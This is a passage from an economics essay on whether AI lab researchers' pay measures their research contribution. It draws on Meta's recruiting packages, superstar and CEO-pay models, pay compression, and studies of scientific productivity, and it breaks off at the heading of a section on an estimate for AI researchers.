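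The press also reports only the most extreme cases. Meta had recruited more than 50 people for its new group by the time Tulloch joined. Particle.news' *Meta Doubles Offer to $250 Million to Secure AI Prodigy Matt Deitke* puts Meta's total budget for top researchers at over $1 billion. If $1 billion covered 50 people, the average package was $20 million, or about $11 million without Pang and Deitke. Over four years, $11 million is less than $3 million a year. Median pay for all Meta research scientists is about $400,000, according to Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*.

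### OpenAI's bonuses and vesting change

OpenAI responded by paying more to people it already employed. In August 2025 it gave one-time bonuses to members of its research and engineering teams, in some cases worth several million dollars, according to CTech, which cites the Journal. Such bonuses can badly distort growth rates. If an engineer who normally earns $1.5 million receives a $3 million bonus, their weight triples for a year and then falls back, even though their work hasn't changed. Spreading the bonus over the time it retains the engineer would fix this, but outsiders seldom know how long that is.

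Retention money also tends to go to people with other offers. Bosworth said that Altman was countering Meta's offers, so a researcher who responded to Meta's recruiters could have received a raise that an equally good colleague did not.

OpenAI later dropped its six-month cliff, which Quartz describes as a wait before equity vests. CTech says that the rule governed when employees could exercise options, which is a different right. If Quartz is right, someone who receives the average of $1.5 million in stock a year and leaves after four months could keep about $500,000 instead of nothing, assuming the stock vests evenly. The same grant is now worth more to a recruit, although its stated value has not changed.

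Quartz compares the bidding to a prisoner's dilemma, in which the labs would all save money by holding pay down together, but none can risk doing so alone. Because the largest bids went to a small group at the top, the bidding distorts pay weights within a lab as well as between years.

### What else the bidder may be buying

A researcher from a leading lab knows which of its unpublished experiments worked. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes Chinese companies competing for "recipes", meaning choices such as model size, the mix of training data and the order of training steps. One recruiter told the publication that only about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining project. Zhou Chang, who had led such work on multimodal models at Alibaba, moved to ByteDance in 2024 and soon helped it make an advance that underlies its Seedance model. Either his ability or the knowledge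 he brought with him could explain that result.

A researcher's knowledge of a recipe should become less valuable to the new employer over time, because the employer needs to learn it only once and methods change. Ability remains useful on the next project. A researcher's second contract at the same lab is therefore better evidence of ability than the first, and so is a bid from a lab that already knows the recipe.

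Bidders may also pay to weaken a rival. 宁明亮Seerning argues that bidders set their price according to how much they would lose if a competitor had the person. Suppose a researcher would add $20 million a year to the profits of either of two labs, and each lab would lose $15 million a year if the other had them. Each lab would then pay up to $35 million a year, and pay weights would overstate the value of the researcher's work by $15 million a year.

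An employee of a large Chinese company told 华尔街见闻 that the company had listed the ten most important people at a competitor and tried to hire them all. It encouraged those who refused to start their own companies and offered to help them find investors. The company gets no research from people who do this, so it can only be paying for the damage to its competitor. ByteDance protects itself by keeping two teams of similar ability in its core research areas. The second team's pay is therefore partly for insurance against losing researchers, rather than for research output.

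Leadership also explains part of the premium. Pang managed about 100 people at Apple, according to heise online's *Apple AI expert poached*, and ran AI infrastructure for Meta's new group. Suppose a leader is paid $50 million a year to run a team of 100 who earn $1 million each. If the team's work is worth what it costs, the leader has to make the team 50 percent more productive to justify the salary. If the team also uses $1 billion of compute a year, an improvement of about 4.5 percent is enough. In a large enough job, a small difference in skill can therefore lead to a very large difference in pay, which is the superstar effect.

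A famous recruit may attract others, and a lab that expects this will pay the first recruit partly for the others. If they also receive high pay, their value is counted twice in the compensation data. Meta tried to buy Thinking Machines and then to hire its staff, and after Tulloch declined, none of his colleagues left, according to TipRanks. He joined Meta later in 2025, and five of the start-up's founding members followed in the spring of 2026. But this is a single case, and the colleagues may have had their own reasons to stay in 2025 and leave in 2026.

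Some of Meta's premium may have compensated people for joining a company they found less appealing. The Decoder reported that some OpenAI employees doubted they would have as much influence at Meta, and one told Wired that the reported sum was about what it would take to get them to move. Mann said that his colleagues turned down large offers because they cared more about Anthropic's mission. If the same person would work at Anthropic for $5 million a year but at Meta only for $25 million, weighting researchers by pay would rate that person five times as highly at Meta.

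### What saving would repay a package?

Mann gave the buyer's case for these sums. A 1 or 5 percent gain in the efficiency of running Anthropic's models, he said, is worth so much that $100 million over four years is "pretty cheap". To break even, a researcher paid $P$ a year has to save a fraction $s$ of a yearly compute budget $C$:

$$s = \frac{P}{C}$$

The package in Mann's example costs $25 million a year. Cutting the cost of running the lab's models by 1 percent would cover that if the lab spends at least $2.5 billion a year on running them. A 5 percent cut would cover it if the lab spends at least $500 million a year.

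The next table applies the formula to the reported packages, assuming Pang's ran for four years. The last column uses the $72 billion that Meta planned to invest in 2025, according to Particle.news. That total is an upper limit, because it includes buildings and equipment that serve Meta's other businesses and last for years.

| Package | Cost per year | Saving needed on $1 billion | On $10 billion | On $72 billion |
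|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | $50 million | 5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Deitke | $62.5 million | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Tulloch's refused offer, at its maximum | $250 million | 25% | 2.5% | 0.35% |

These required savings are small for a company with a large budget, even after allowing for failures. If only one recruit in ten succeeds, each success has to save ten times as much, which for Pang's package means 5 percent of a $10 billion budget. The more serious problem is that someone else might have found the same saving. A 2 percent saving on $10 billion is worth $200 million a year, but if an existing employee would have found it six months later, the recruit has added only $100 million.

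Pay is a poor measure of ability across labs or years because the value of the same skill depends on a lab's compute budget. A researcher who can save 0.5 percent of a lab's compute spending is worth $5 million a year to a lab that spends $1 billion on compute and $50 million to one that spends $10 billion. If a lab's compute budget grows tenfold, weighting labor by pay could count the same person as ten times as much labor.

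Some bidders may have wanted a much larger prize than lower costs. Freethink's *Silicon Valley has entered its superstar engineer era* argues that labs bid so high because the first to build human-level AI could become the most valuable company in history. If winning were worth $1 trillion, a $200 million package would pay for itself by raising the chance of winning by 0.02 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, so a lab bidding on this basis cannot check whether its price is right, either before or after the hire. A sports team can at least estimate ticket sales before it signs a player.

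### Meta's campaign as a test

If Meta's recruits were exceptional, its models should have improved. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 on its Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, published the same month.

Meta also struggled to keep people. It hired 778 research scientists in the year to August 2026 and lost 785, according to data from People in AI that 宁明亮Seerning cites. Its yearly departure rate of about 19 percent was the highest of four leading labs and implies that it had about 4,100 research scientists. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 percent over the same period. The data come from LinkedIn profiles and keyword searches, so they can indicate the direction of change but not exact counts.

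Meta's effective labor could have grown despite a net loss of seven people. Suppose that 50 of the 778 recruits earned $5 million a year and that everyone else, including all the leavers, earned $1 million. If each $1 million of annual pay counts as one unit of labor, the arrivals would add 978 units and the departures would remove 785, a gain of nearly 5 percent for the whole pool. The gain would be smaller if some of the leavers were stars, and at least one of them, Pang, was.

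We don't know what Meta would have scored without the recruits, so we can't count the gap between 44 and 65 against them. Meta started behind and its rivals kept improving while it rebuilt, so it could have gained more than any of them and still ranked well below the leader. 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026) describes Meta's recent models as competitive.

The scores may also miss the recruits' best work. Artificial Analysis had not scored Muse Wonder Full, the stronger version. It found that the smaller Muse Ember scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task, an achievement that a ranking by score alone would not show. Some recruits had little time to affect any of these models. Pang left months before the launch, although Tulloch delayed his departure until Muse was out, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). Others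 may have needed the tools and colleagues they had at their old labs, and a team of highly paid newcomers can be badly managed.

A better result would not have settled the question either, because it could have come from the chips, the data or training methods learned at rival labs. Meta was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centers, and in 2025 it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data. That deal also brought in Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new group, so the investment is hard to separate from the hiring.

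Meta could run a fairer test with its own records by comparing teams that gained a highly paid recruit with similar teams that tried to hire one and failed. It could measure how much compute each team needed to reach the same result before and after the offer. The teams whose candidates refused would show roughly how much progress Meta would have made without the new hires.

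## Does a large gap in pay imply a large gap in ability?

Weighting researchers by pay assumes that someone who earns ten times as much as a colleague contributes ten times as much to research. Economists have several reasons to doubt this. Competition can turn a small difference in ability into a large difference in pay. Pay scales can also hide real differences in ability, as can researchers' willingness to accept less pay for work they love.

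### Money and research are different products

*Productivity Does Not Explain Wages* (Economics from the Top Down, 2019) compares two potato farms whose workers each grow the same amount. One farm sells its potatoes for $100 a ton and the other for $200. The second farm has twice the sales per worker, but its workers are no more productive.

When economists assume that pay equals marginal product, they mean the money value of the extra output, not the tons. A researcher's pay can therefore be split into three parts:

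$$p_i = k_i \, v_i \, q_i$$

Here $q_i$ is what person $i$ contributes to research, $v_i$ is what one unit of that contribution is worth to the employer, and $k_i$ is the share of that value the employer pays out. The weights in a pay-weighted headcount should reflect the ratio between people's $q$, but pay also depends on $v$ and $k$. Suppose Eva contributes twice as much research as Dan and works on a model that earns five times as much from each improvement as his does. If both receive the same share of the value, Eva earns ten times as much as Dan, so pay weights count her as ten of him instead of two.

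A gap in contribution need not reflect an equal gap in ability, because a researcher's contribution also depends on chips, data and colleagues. Dan might contribute more if he had Eva's computing budget. We can't avoid the problem with prices by counting research output directly, as one can count tons of potatoes, because no two research insights are the same.

### Rosen's superstar effect

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in ability can lead to large differences in pay. This happens when one person's work can reach a large market and a larger quantity of slightly worse work is a poor substitute for it. Usain Bolt won the 100 meters at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and no team of slightly slower runners could have combined to beat him.

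The same arithmetic applies to an AI model. Two researchers propose rival training methods, and the lab can use only one of them. The first method would make each user worth $1.00 more a year, and the second $1.01. The better method brings in an extra $10 a year with 1,000 users and an extra $10 million a year with a billion, so at the larger scale the lab could pay that method's inventor up to $10 million more for an idea that is 1 percent better.

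Pay is more unequal in jobs where one worker can reach many people, as Rosen's argument predicts. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4, according to the federal data that Epoch AI uses. Irregular work probably also makes actors' earnings more unequal, so the number of people they reach may not explain the whole difference.

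In Epoch AI's essay, Anson Ho applies Rosen's argument to AI researchers. Besides the tenfold pay gap within the leading labs, he suggests that superstars may earn over a hundred times as much as an AI postdoc. He roughly estimates that a postdoc earns about $50,000 a year and a superstar over $30 million. The superstar figure comes from news reports, so it has the same weaknesses as the reported offers. Ho thinks a researcher who is only twice as good as the median could earn far more than twice as much.

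Both of Rosen's conditions seem to hold at the leading labs. A handful of models serve ChatGPT's almost one billion users, so one person's improvement can reach all of them. Labs also have too little compute to test every idea, so much depends on research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, and two people with fairly good taste are not a substitute for one with excellent taste.

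### A lab with ten experiments

Ho imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" researcher from two. Hiring more of the very good researchers hardly helps, because they find the same two insights.

The difference in pay depends on what an insight is worth. If very good researchers produce two insights each and earn $1 million, and a superstar produces three, the lab can afford to pay the superstar $1 million plus the value of the third insight.

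| Value of one insight | Most the lab would pay the superstar | Ratio of pay | Ratio of insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $2 million | 2 | 1.5 |
| $10 million | $11 million | 11 | 1.5 |
| $100 million | $101 million | 101 | 1.5 |

The researchers are the same in every row, but weighting them by pay would count the superstar as anything from 2 to 101 very good researchers. No exchange rate would be right here, because the superstar adds an insight, while a second very good researcher adds nothing. Tadepalli raised the same difficulty about adding up freshmen to match Alec Radford.

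More compute would reduce the superstar's advantage. If a very good researcher kept getting insights from a fifth of their experiments, 15 experiments would yield three insights. The lab would then pay the superstar at most $1 million plus the cost of five extra experiments. At $2 million per experiment, the limit is $11 million, however valuable the insights are.

The example also assumes that all the very good researchers miss the same insight. If each instead had a two-in-three chance of finding each of the three insights, independently of the other researchers, one researcher would still find two on average, but five together would find 2.99. With insights worth $100 million each, a lab that hired those five for $5 million in total would expect only about $1.2 million less value than the superstar would produce, so it would pay the superstar at most about $6.2 million, not $101 million.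 Colleagues who read the same papers and discuss the same results are unlikely to be fully independent, so the most a real lab would pay probably lies between these figures.

Pay also depends on how many other people have the same skill. Ho cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers search for ideas independently, like people picking apples from a tree, and find them more slowly as fewer remain. If each researcher finds a tenth of the remaining ideas, the first finds 10 out of 100 and the tenth finds about 4, even though all ten are equally able. By the same logic, having more superstars could lower top pay without making any of them worse at research.

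Large differences in contribution are still possible. As Ho notes, research may require several skills whose effects multiply, so small advantages compound. Someone who is 1.5 times as good as a colleague at each of five such skills would contribute 7.6 times as much.

### What chief executives' pay suggests

Ho found the superstar effect hard to quantify for AI researchers, but economists have estimated it for chief executives. Executives are a useful comparison because their pay is also very high and very unequal. However, a $100 million signing bonus would be nearly six times the median pay of S&P chief executives in 2024, which was $17.1 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

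Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), built a model in which an abler executive raises a company's value by a larger percentage. A given amount of ability is therefore worth more to a larger company. The largest company outbids all others for the best executive, the second largest hires the second best, and so on down the list. The pay of the executive ranked $n$ is

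$$w(n) = D \; S(n_*)^{\beta/\alpha} \; S(n)^{\gamma-\beta/\alpha}$$

$S(n)$ is the value of the executive's own company, and $S(n_*)$ is the value of a reference company, the 250th largest. $D$ is a constant that reflects how much talent matters and how it varies. The other symbols describe how unequal company sizes are ($\alpha$), how talent thins out near the top ($\beta$), and how an executive's effect grows with the size of the company ($\gamma$). Gabaix and Landier estimate that $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are about 1 and $\beta$ is about 2/3, which gives

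$$w(n) = D \; S(n_*)^{2/3} \; S(n)^{1/3}$$

A company eight times as large as another in the same year pays its executive twice as much. But if every large company becomes eight times as large, pay rises eightfold, because they all bid more for the same people.

Gabaix and Landier then asked how much the 250th company would gain if it could have the best executive at no extra cost. In 2004 the median executive among the 500 best paid earned $8.34 million, and the 250th company was worth $25 billion. As a share of the company's value, the gain is

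$$\left(\frac{\alpha\gamma}{\beta}-1\right)\left(1-250^{-\beta}\right)\frac{w(n_*)}{S(n_*)} = 0.5 \times 0.975 \times \frac{\$8.34\text{ million}}{\$25\text{ billion}} \approx 0.016\%$$

A company run by the best executive instead of the 250th would be worth 0.016 percent more, or about $4 million, yet the best executive earns 6.3 times as much as the 250th. The 0.016 percent is not the ratio of the two people's abilities, which cannot be calculated from the model.

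A similar result follows without the formula. If a $25 billion company won't pay an extra $25 million for a better executive, it must expect that person to raise its value by less than 0.1 percent. Likewise, an AI lab worth $1 trillion that won't pay an extra $50 million for a researcher must expect that person to raise its value by less than 0.005 percent.

Both results concern ability as employers perceive it. Companies judge executives from noisy signals such as past performance, and Gabaix and Landier think the true differences in ability are larger. Their figure also assumes that an executive's effect is permanent. If it lasts only a year, the better executive adds about a quarter of 1 percent to that year's earnings.

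Changes in pay over time support the idea that company size affects pay. The value of large US companies and the pay of their chief executives both rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that company values fell by 17 percent and executive pay by 28 percent between 2007 and 2009, before both partly recovered. Executives are unlikely to have lost more than a quarter of their ability in two years. However, US executive pay barely changed between 1936 and 1970, and Japanese pay did not keep up with company values in the 1980s, so company size explains pay much better in some periods and countries than in others.

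If AI researchers' pay followed the same rule, pay weights would rise in proportion to the labs' valuations. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026. If all the leading labs had grown at that rate, then under this rule they would have paid the same researchers about four times as much.

A pay ratio can exaggerate a difference in ability and still understate the difference in what two people's jobs contribute. When Gabaix and Landier extended the model to other senior managers, a job with eight times the impact on a company paid only twice as much, because much of that impact comes from the job itself and many people could do it almost equally well. Taken literally, this rule would mean that a researcher paid ten times as much as a colleague has a job with a thousand times the impact. Probably few labs have gaps that large.

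### Reasons why pay may understate differences

The economist Robert Frank argued in 1984 that employers pay their best workers less than they contribute and their weakest workers more. One of his examples was the University of Michigan's 1983–84 pay scale for economists, which was flatter than one would expect if salaries matched productivity (Cafe Hayek, 2007).

Frank's explanation is that people care how their pay compares with their colleagues' pay. Friedman explains in *Robert Frank, Status, and Income Redistribution* that a less productive worker makes the others feel more successful, which is valuable to the employer. The best workers accept lower pay in return for high status, and the others receive extra pay for their lower status.

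In the toy lab, 90 ordinary researchers contribute $1 million each and the ten best contribute $10 million each. Suppose each of the ten gives up $1.8 million for status, and the lab divides the money equally among the other 90. The best researchers are then paid $8.2 million each and the others $1.2 million. The ratio between the two falls from 10 to 6.8, and the pay-weighted headcount falls from 190 to 158. The payroll is still $190 million, so dividing it by an outside wage would give the right answer.

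Formal pay scales can have the same effect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that the company assigns each recruit to a level and does not negotiate it (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*). If pay depends only on the level, it cannot be used to measure differences between people on the same level. Those differences matter more when the levels are broader.

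Employers' eagerness to hire abler workers also suggests that pay is compressed, meaning that it varies less than ability does. If pay rose in exact proportion to ability, a company would gain nothing by hiring an abler person, since it would pay the full difference in wages. Bet On It's *Why Do Firms Prefer More Able Workers?* discusses a model that explains this preference, as well as why companies compress pay and keep it secret. On this view, labs pursue the best researchers so eagerly because those researchers are worth more than they are paid.

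Employers can also hold pay down when workers have few other places to go. A scientist whose skills are useful only for training the largest models may have a handful of possible employers, while an ordinary engineer can choose among thousands. If that lets a lab pay the scientist 40 percent of what they contribute and the engineer 80 percent, a tenfold gap in contribution becomes a fivefold gap in pay. Across the US workforce as a whole, however, employers have gained power mainly over rank-and-file workers, including many with college degrees, according to Economic Policy Institute research. Star researchers with several offers may likewise have more bargaining power than their colleagues, and the pay gap would then be wider than the gap in contribution.

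#### Accepting less for better work

Scientists may also give up pay for work they enjoy. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, surveyed biologists who were finishing their postdoctoral training and had more than one job offer. Comparing offers to the same person removes differences in ability. Employers that allowed their scientists to publish offered about 25 percent less.

The discount for jobs that allow publishing disappeared when Stern compared offers across different people. Employers that allow publishing tend to attract better scientists, and their higher ability raised their pay enough to roughly offset the discount. Anyone who judged these scientists by salary alone would have concluded that they were only as good as scientists at employers that don't allow publishing.

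This part of the analysis used only 123 offers, and more than 90 percent of them allowed publishing, so the estimate depends on about a dozen that did not. When Stern excluded academic jobs, the discount shrank and became only marginally significant. A separate measure, the strength of an employer's incentives to publish, was also associated with lower pay.

Abler researchers may accept a larger discount in pay in return for being allowed to publish. *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that some would give up publishing without extra pay, while abler scientists tended to ask for a larger premium. The gap in pay between the best researchers and their colleagues is therefore narrower at a lab that allows publishing, which can save the most on its best people, and wider at a secretive lab, which has to pay them the largest premium. Most of the leading AI labs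 now keep their main methods secret, so gaps in pay there may exaggerate differences in ability.

A lab's mission can work the same way as freedom to publish. Amodei and his co-founder Benjamin Mann both credited the mission when employees turned down Meta's offers, which Anthropic did not match. Burleigh reports that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. But those who stayed also held equity in a company then valued at $61.5 billion, and its valuation had risen about 24-fold by November 2026. Some of that growth came from new investment, but a researcher who cared only about money could still have had good reason to stay.

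A lab's mission distorts comparisons of pay within the lab only if some researchers accept a larger pay discount for the mission than others. Fore quotes one applicant who told Anthropic that they would not be happy if its stock fell to zero, so candidates do seem to differ. If the best researchers are also the most committed to the mission, weighting researchers by pay gives them too little weight.

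### Reasons why pay may overstate differences

Companies sometimes pay for rank instead of output. In the theory of tournaments, which Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen proposed in 1981, a high salary at the top encourages everyone below to work harder for promotion. Four researchers who earn $2 million each might compete to become head of research on $10 million. If their chances are equal, each has an expected raise of $2 million a year. The winner may be only slightly better than the others, and part of the $10 million rewards effort that all four made before the promotion.

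Frank's earlier work on companies emphasized flat pay, but he also wrote about winner-take-all markets, where a small difference in performance can bring an enormous difference in reward. He contrasts these markets with piece rates, under which a worker who assembles 101 widgets earns 1 percent more than one who assembles 100. AI labs could have both flat pay scales for most of their staff and very large rewards for the few people whom rival labs want.

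#### Sharing the company's profits

Two equally good researchers could earn different amounts because one works for a more profitable company, which may share some of its profits with staff. Dickens and Katz found large differences in pay between industries for seemingly similar work. Industries with more market power tended to pay more, but they could not separate the effect of market power from that of other factors, such as education and the amount of equipment per worker.

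Spending on equipment has a similar effect. In his letter *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng notes that a typical software start-up might spend 70 to 80 percent of its money on salaries. A company that trains large models spends most of its money on chips, so it can pay its relatively few employees very well. Ng compares it with Netflix, which spends so much on films and shows that it can afford above-market pay for its 14,000 employees. Foxconn, a manufacturer with more than a million workers, must be far more careful about wages.

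The effect on the pay ratio within a lab depends on how the lab divides the money. Suppose the toy lab pays out $100 million of its profits to its researchers, and their research stays the same. If everyone gets an extra $1 million, an ordinary researcher earns $2 million and a top researcher earns $11 million, so the ratio falls from 10 to 5.5. If the top ten get all of the money, they earn $20 million each and the ratio rises to 20.

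#### Bidding races

A few aggressive bidders can raise pay for everyone. In Gabaix and Landier's model, the pay of all chief executives doubles if 10 percent of companies decide to pay twice as much as similar companies, but falls by only 9 percent if 10 percent decide to pay half as much. The increase is larger because the companies that pay more compete for the best people, and every other company must match them or accept someone weaker. OpenAI's bonuses in response to Meta's campaign suggest that the same can happen in AI.

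The value of winning such a race can also differ from the value of the research. Epoch AI compares the labs with high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade a fraction of a second faster than rivals, which brings almost no benefit to society.

Labs' mistakes in valuing researchers also push up top pay. If a researcher is worth $10 million a year to each of five labs, and the labs' estimates vary around that value with a standard deviation of $5 million, the highest estimate will average $15.8 million and the second highest $12.5 million. If each lab bids up to its estimate, the winner only has to beat the second-highest, so it will overpay by about $2.5 million on average. A careful lab would bid less to allow for this. Colleagues on a fixed pay scale aren't overpaid in this way, so the error widens the pay gap between them and the researcher the labs bid for.

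Amodei made a similar complaint about Meta's offers. According to Burleigh, he said that if Mark Zuckerberg "throws a dart at a dart board and hits your name," you should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. Amodei had an incentive to say this because he was trying to keep staff without matching the offers, but he could also compare the offers with what he knew of the people who received them.

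### What employers know

Employers still know far more about their researchers than outsiders do. A lab's managers see failed experiments, unpublished methods and code reviews, and know who fixed a broken training run. They can distinguish the person who had the idea for a paper from the 40 co-authors. A lab also has an incentive to judge its researchers accurately, because it wastes money on those it overrates and may lose those it underrates to a rival.

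This gives pay an advantage over opinion polls, job titles and citation counts, which cost no one money when they are wrong. It is another reason to trust a renewed contract more than a first offer, which depends much more on reputation.

Employers seem to respond to ability that outsiders can see. Schneier on Security's *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* cites a 2025 paper on AI researchers who move from universities to industry. Highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The two groups differ in career length as well as citations, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to citations alone. The comparison also does not measure pay.

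Stern's study of biologists is better evidence about pay. Even among people with doctorates, and after allowing for whether a job permitted publishing, a scientist at the 75th percentile could expect a salary nearly 40 percent above the median, and one at the 25th percentile nearly 40 percent below it. Employers evidently saw large differences between people with similar qualifications. But the higher salary was only about 2.3 times the lower one, far smaller than the tenfold gap at AI labs.

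### When the order is right but the ratios are wrong

Pay can rank researchers correctly by ability without showing how much their abilities differ. In Gabaix and Landier's model, the best-paid executive is always the most able, because the largest company hires the best person. Under Frank's flat pay scales, the best workers also earn the most, even though they give up some pay.

Ranking researchers correctly is enough to identify a lab's most important ones, but not to calculate its total labor. In the toy lab, ten people earn ten times as much as the other 90. The table shows the lab's total labor under different assumptions about how much the ten contribute, counting an ordinary researcher as one unit.

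| What each top researcher contributes | Total labor | Share from the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units, as in Ho's example | 105 | 14% |
| 3 units | 120 | 25% |
| 10 units, in proportion to pay | 190 | 53% |
| 15 units, if the lab compresses pay | 240 | 63% |

Every row has the same ranking and the same payroll. To choose between the rows, an analyst would need to measure the work of some researchers at different points on the pay scale without using their pay.

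Pay can rank two people in the wrong order when it differs for reasons unrelated to their work. A researcher who accepts 25 percent less for a job they love will rank below a colleague who contributes slightly less and accepts no discount. This discount can reverse the order only if the researcher contributes less than a third more than the colleague. A single outside offer that multiplies someone's pay by ten can move them past almost anyone. Because the top tenth of a lab's staff receive most of the outside offers, pay records are probably better at separating that tenth from everyone else than at ranking the people within it.

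## Do a few researchers do most of the effective work?

Testing whether the best-paid researchers contribute most requires a measure of their work that does not depend on pay. Scholars have counted scientists' papers since the 1920s. Economists have asked professors what extra resources would be worth to them, and have studied what happened to colleagues when a leading scientist died, lost a post or moved. Output is very uneven by almost every measure, but estimates of the gaps differ widely. For AI researchers, one prominent estimate of the gaps in output is well below the gaps in pay.

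### Lotka's count of chemists and physicists

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted each author's entries in the index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916, for surnames beginning with A or B. He made a similar count from a history of physics that listed only outstanding contributions. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) reports that in both cases about 60 percent of people had only one contribution, and the number with *n* contributions was about 1/*n*² of the number with one. Out of 1,000 scientists who fit this pattern, about 608 would have one paper, 152 would have two, 68 would have three and six would have ten.

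Lotka's law is least reliable for the most prolific scientists, who matter most here. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016) shows that Lotka left out chemists with more than 30 entries when he fitted his curve. Those chemists had 3,818 entries in total and at least 31 each, so there were at most 123 of them among the 6,891 chemists. Fewer than 2 percent of the chemists therefore had about 17 percent of the entries. If Lotka's law had held up to the highest count, 346, chemists with more than 30 entries would have had about 38 percent.

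The 346 entries belonged to the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden. Lotka credited joint papers only to the senior author, so Abderhalden's total includes work by his co-authors. Lotka suggested in a footnote that such cases perhaps needed separate treatment.

### Why several skills produce a long tail

William Shockley's *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) found that some scientists published at least 50 times as fast as others. According to *Economic returns of research*, his data included 88 research staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory, whose output followed a lognormal distribution. In such a distribution, the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, and output itself has a long tail of very productive people.

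Shockley argued that publishing takes several abilities, such as finding a good problem, recognizing a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop and write it up. If output is the product of these abilities, its logarithm is their sum:

$$P = F_1 \times F_2 \times \dots \times F_k \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ln P = \ln F_1 + \ln F_2 + \dots + \ln F_k$$

The sum of many separate influences tends toward a bell curve, so their product tends toward a lognormal distribution. Multiplication also makes small advantages compound, as Ho noted.

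Few people are better at everything, and how much more the top researchers produce than the median researcher depends on how correlated their abilities are. Suppose output is the product of eight abilities, and a person one standard deviation above the median in any of them is 16 percent better at it. If the abilities are uncorrelated, a researcher three standard deviations above the median in overall output produces about 3.5 times as much as the median researcher. If they are perfectly correlated, the ratio is about 35.

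Shockley also compared output with salary, and found that a researcher had to produce 30 to 50 percent more to earn 10 percent more. At that rate, someone paid twice as much as a colleague would produce 7 to 19 times as much. This fits the compressed pay scales that Frank described, although AI labs today pay their top researchers very differently than a 1950s laboratory did.

Later researchers have argued over whether the tail is lognormal or follows a power law like Lotka's, in which extreme cases are more common. The two are easy to confuse because a lognormal with a large spread looks like a power law over a wide range. *Leaky Pipelines* notes that people who fit power laws do not always compare them carefully with a lognormal. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) makes that comparison for a group of highly productive researchers and finds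 that the lognormal fits much better. *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists* (2009), which covers authors in six journals, finds a lognormal shape for most authors but a heavier tail at the top. A lognormal is therefore a reasonable starting point, but it may understate the output of a few extremely productive researchers.

### Does the long tail come from the people or the measure?

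O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, looked for the same pattern in other jobs, using 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. A power law fitted about 94 percent of the samples better than a bell curve. This result is strong evidence against the bell curve, but not much evidence for a power law over a lognormal.

Their measures may also exaggerate the tail. They counted researchers' articles in each field's top journals and entertainers' successes, such as award nominations. In *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied that such counts leave out many people who do the job and record only exceptional successes. They found distributions much closer to a bell curve when the measure covered the full range of workers and performance.

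A cutoff can turn a moderate difference in quality into a large difference in apparent productivity. Suppose a journal accepts only papers that are at least two standard deviations better than one researcher's average, and a colleague's papers are on average one standard deviation better. The journal would accept 2.3 percent of the first researcher's papers and 16 percent of the colleague's, so the colleague would appear seven times as productive. But exceptional successes may be what an AI lab needs. If a training method is useless unless it beats the current one, the number of successes is a better measure of what the lab wants than average quality.

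Aguinis, Joo and colleagues (2016) analyzed 229 datasets and found that power laws were more likely in complex jobs with a lot of autonomy and in jobs where one success makes the next easier. AI research seems to have all these features. But if success brings more success, part of a star's lead comes from earlier luck. A researcher whose first experiment works may get more compute for the second and pull ahead of an equally able colleague.

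### Asking professors what resources are worth

*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses a survey instead of paper counts. The survey asked professors at about 150 US institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. A professor who expects to achieve more with each dollar of funding should be willing to give up more salary for it, after accounting for how much that professor values money, research and free time. The median professor would pay 10 cents for a dollar of research funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administration.

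By this method, a professor at the 90th percentile of productivity is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th percentile in the same broad field. Within narrower fields, and after further adjustments, the ratio is about 29. If productivity is lognormal, a professor three standard deviations above the median would be about 100 times as productive as the median professor based on the first ratio, or about 50 times based on the second.

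These ratios are probably too high. The professors were answering hypothetical questions, and an overconfident professor would look like a productive one. Bertolotti and colleagues call their results plausible upper bounds, and they cannot separate ability from advantages built up over a career. Their estimates rise with papers, citations and grants, which suggests that the answers contain real information. They estimate that about half of the variation in scientific output comes from differences in productivity, and the rest from things like funding and time.

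### The estimate of 3.7 for AI researchers

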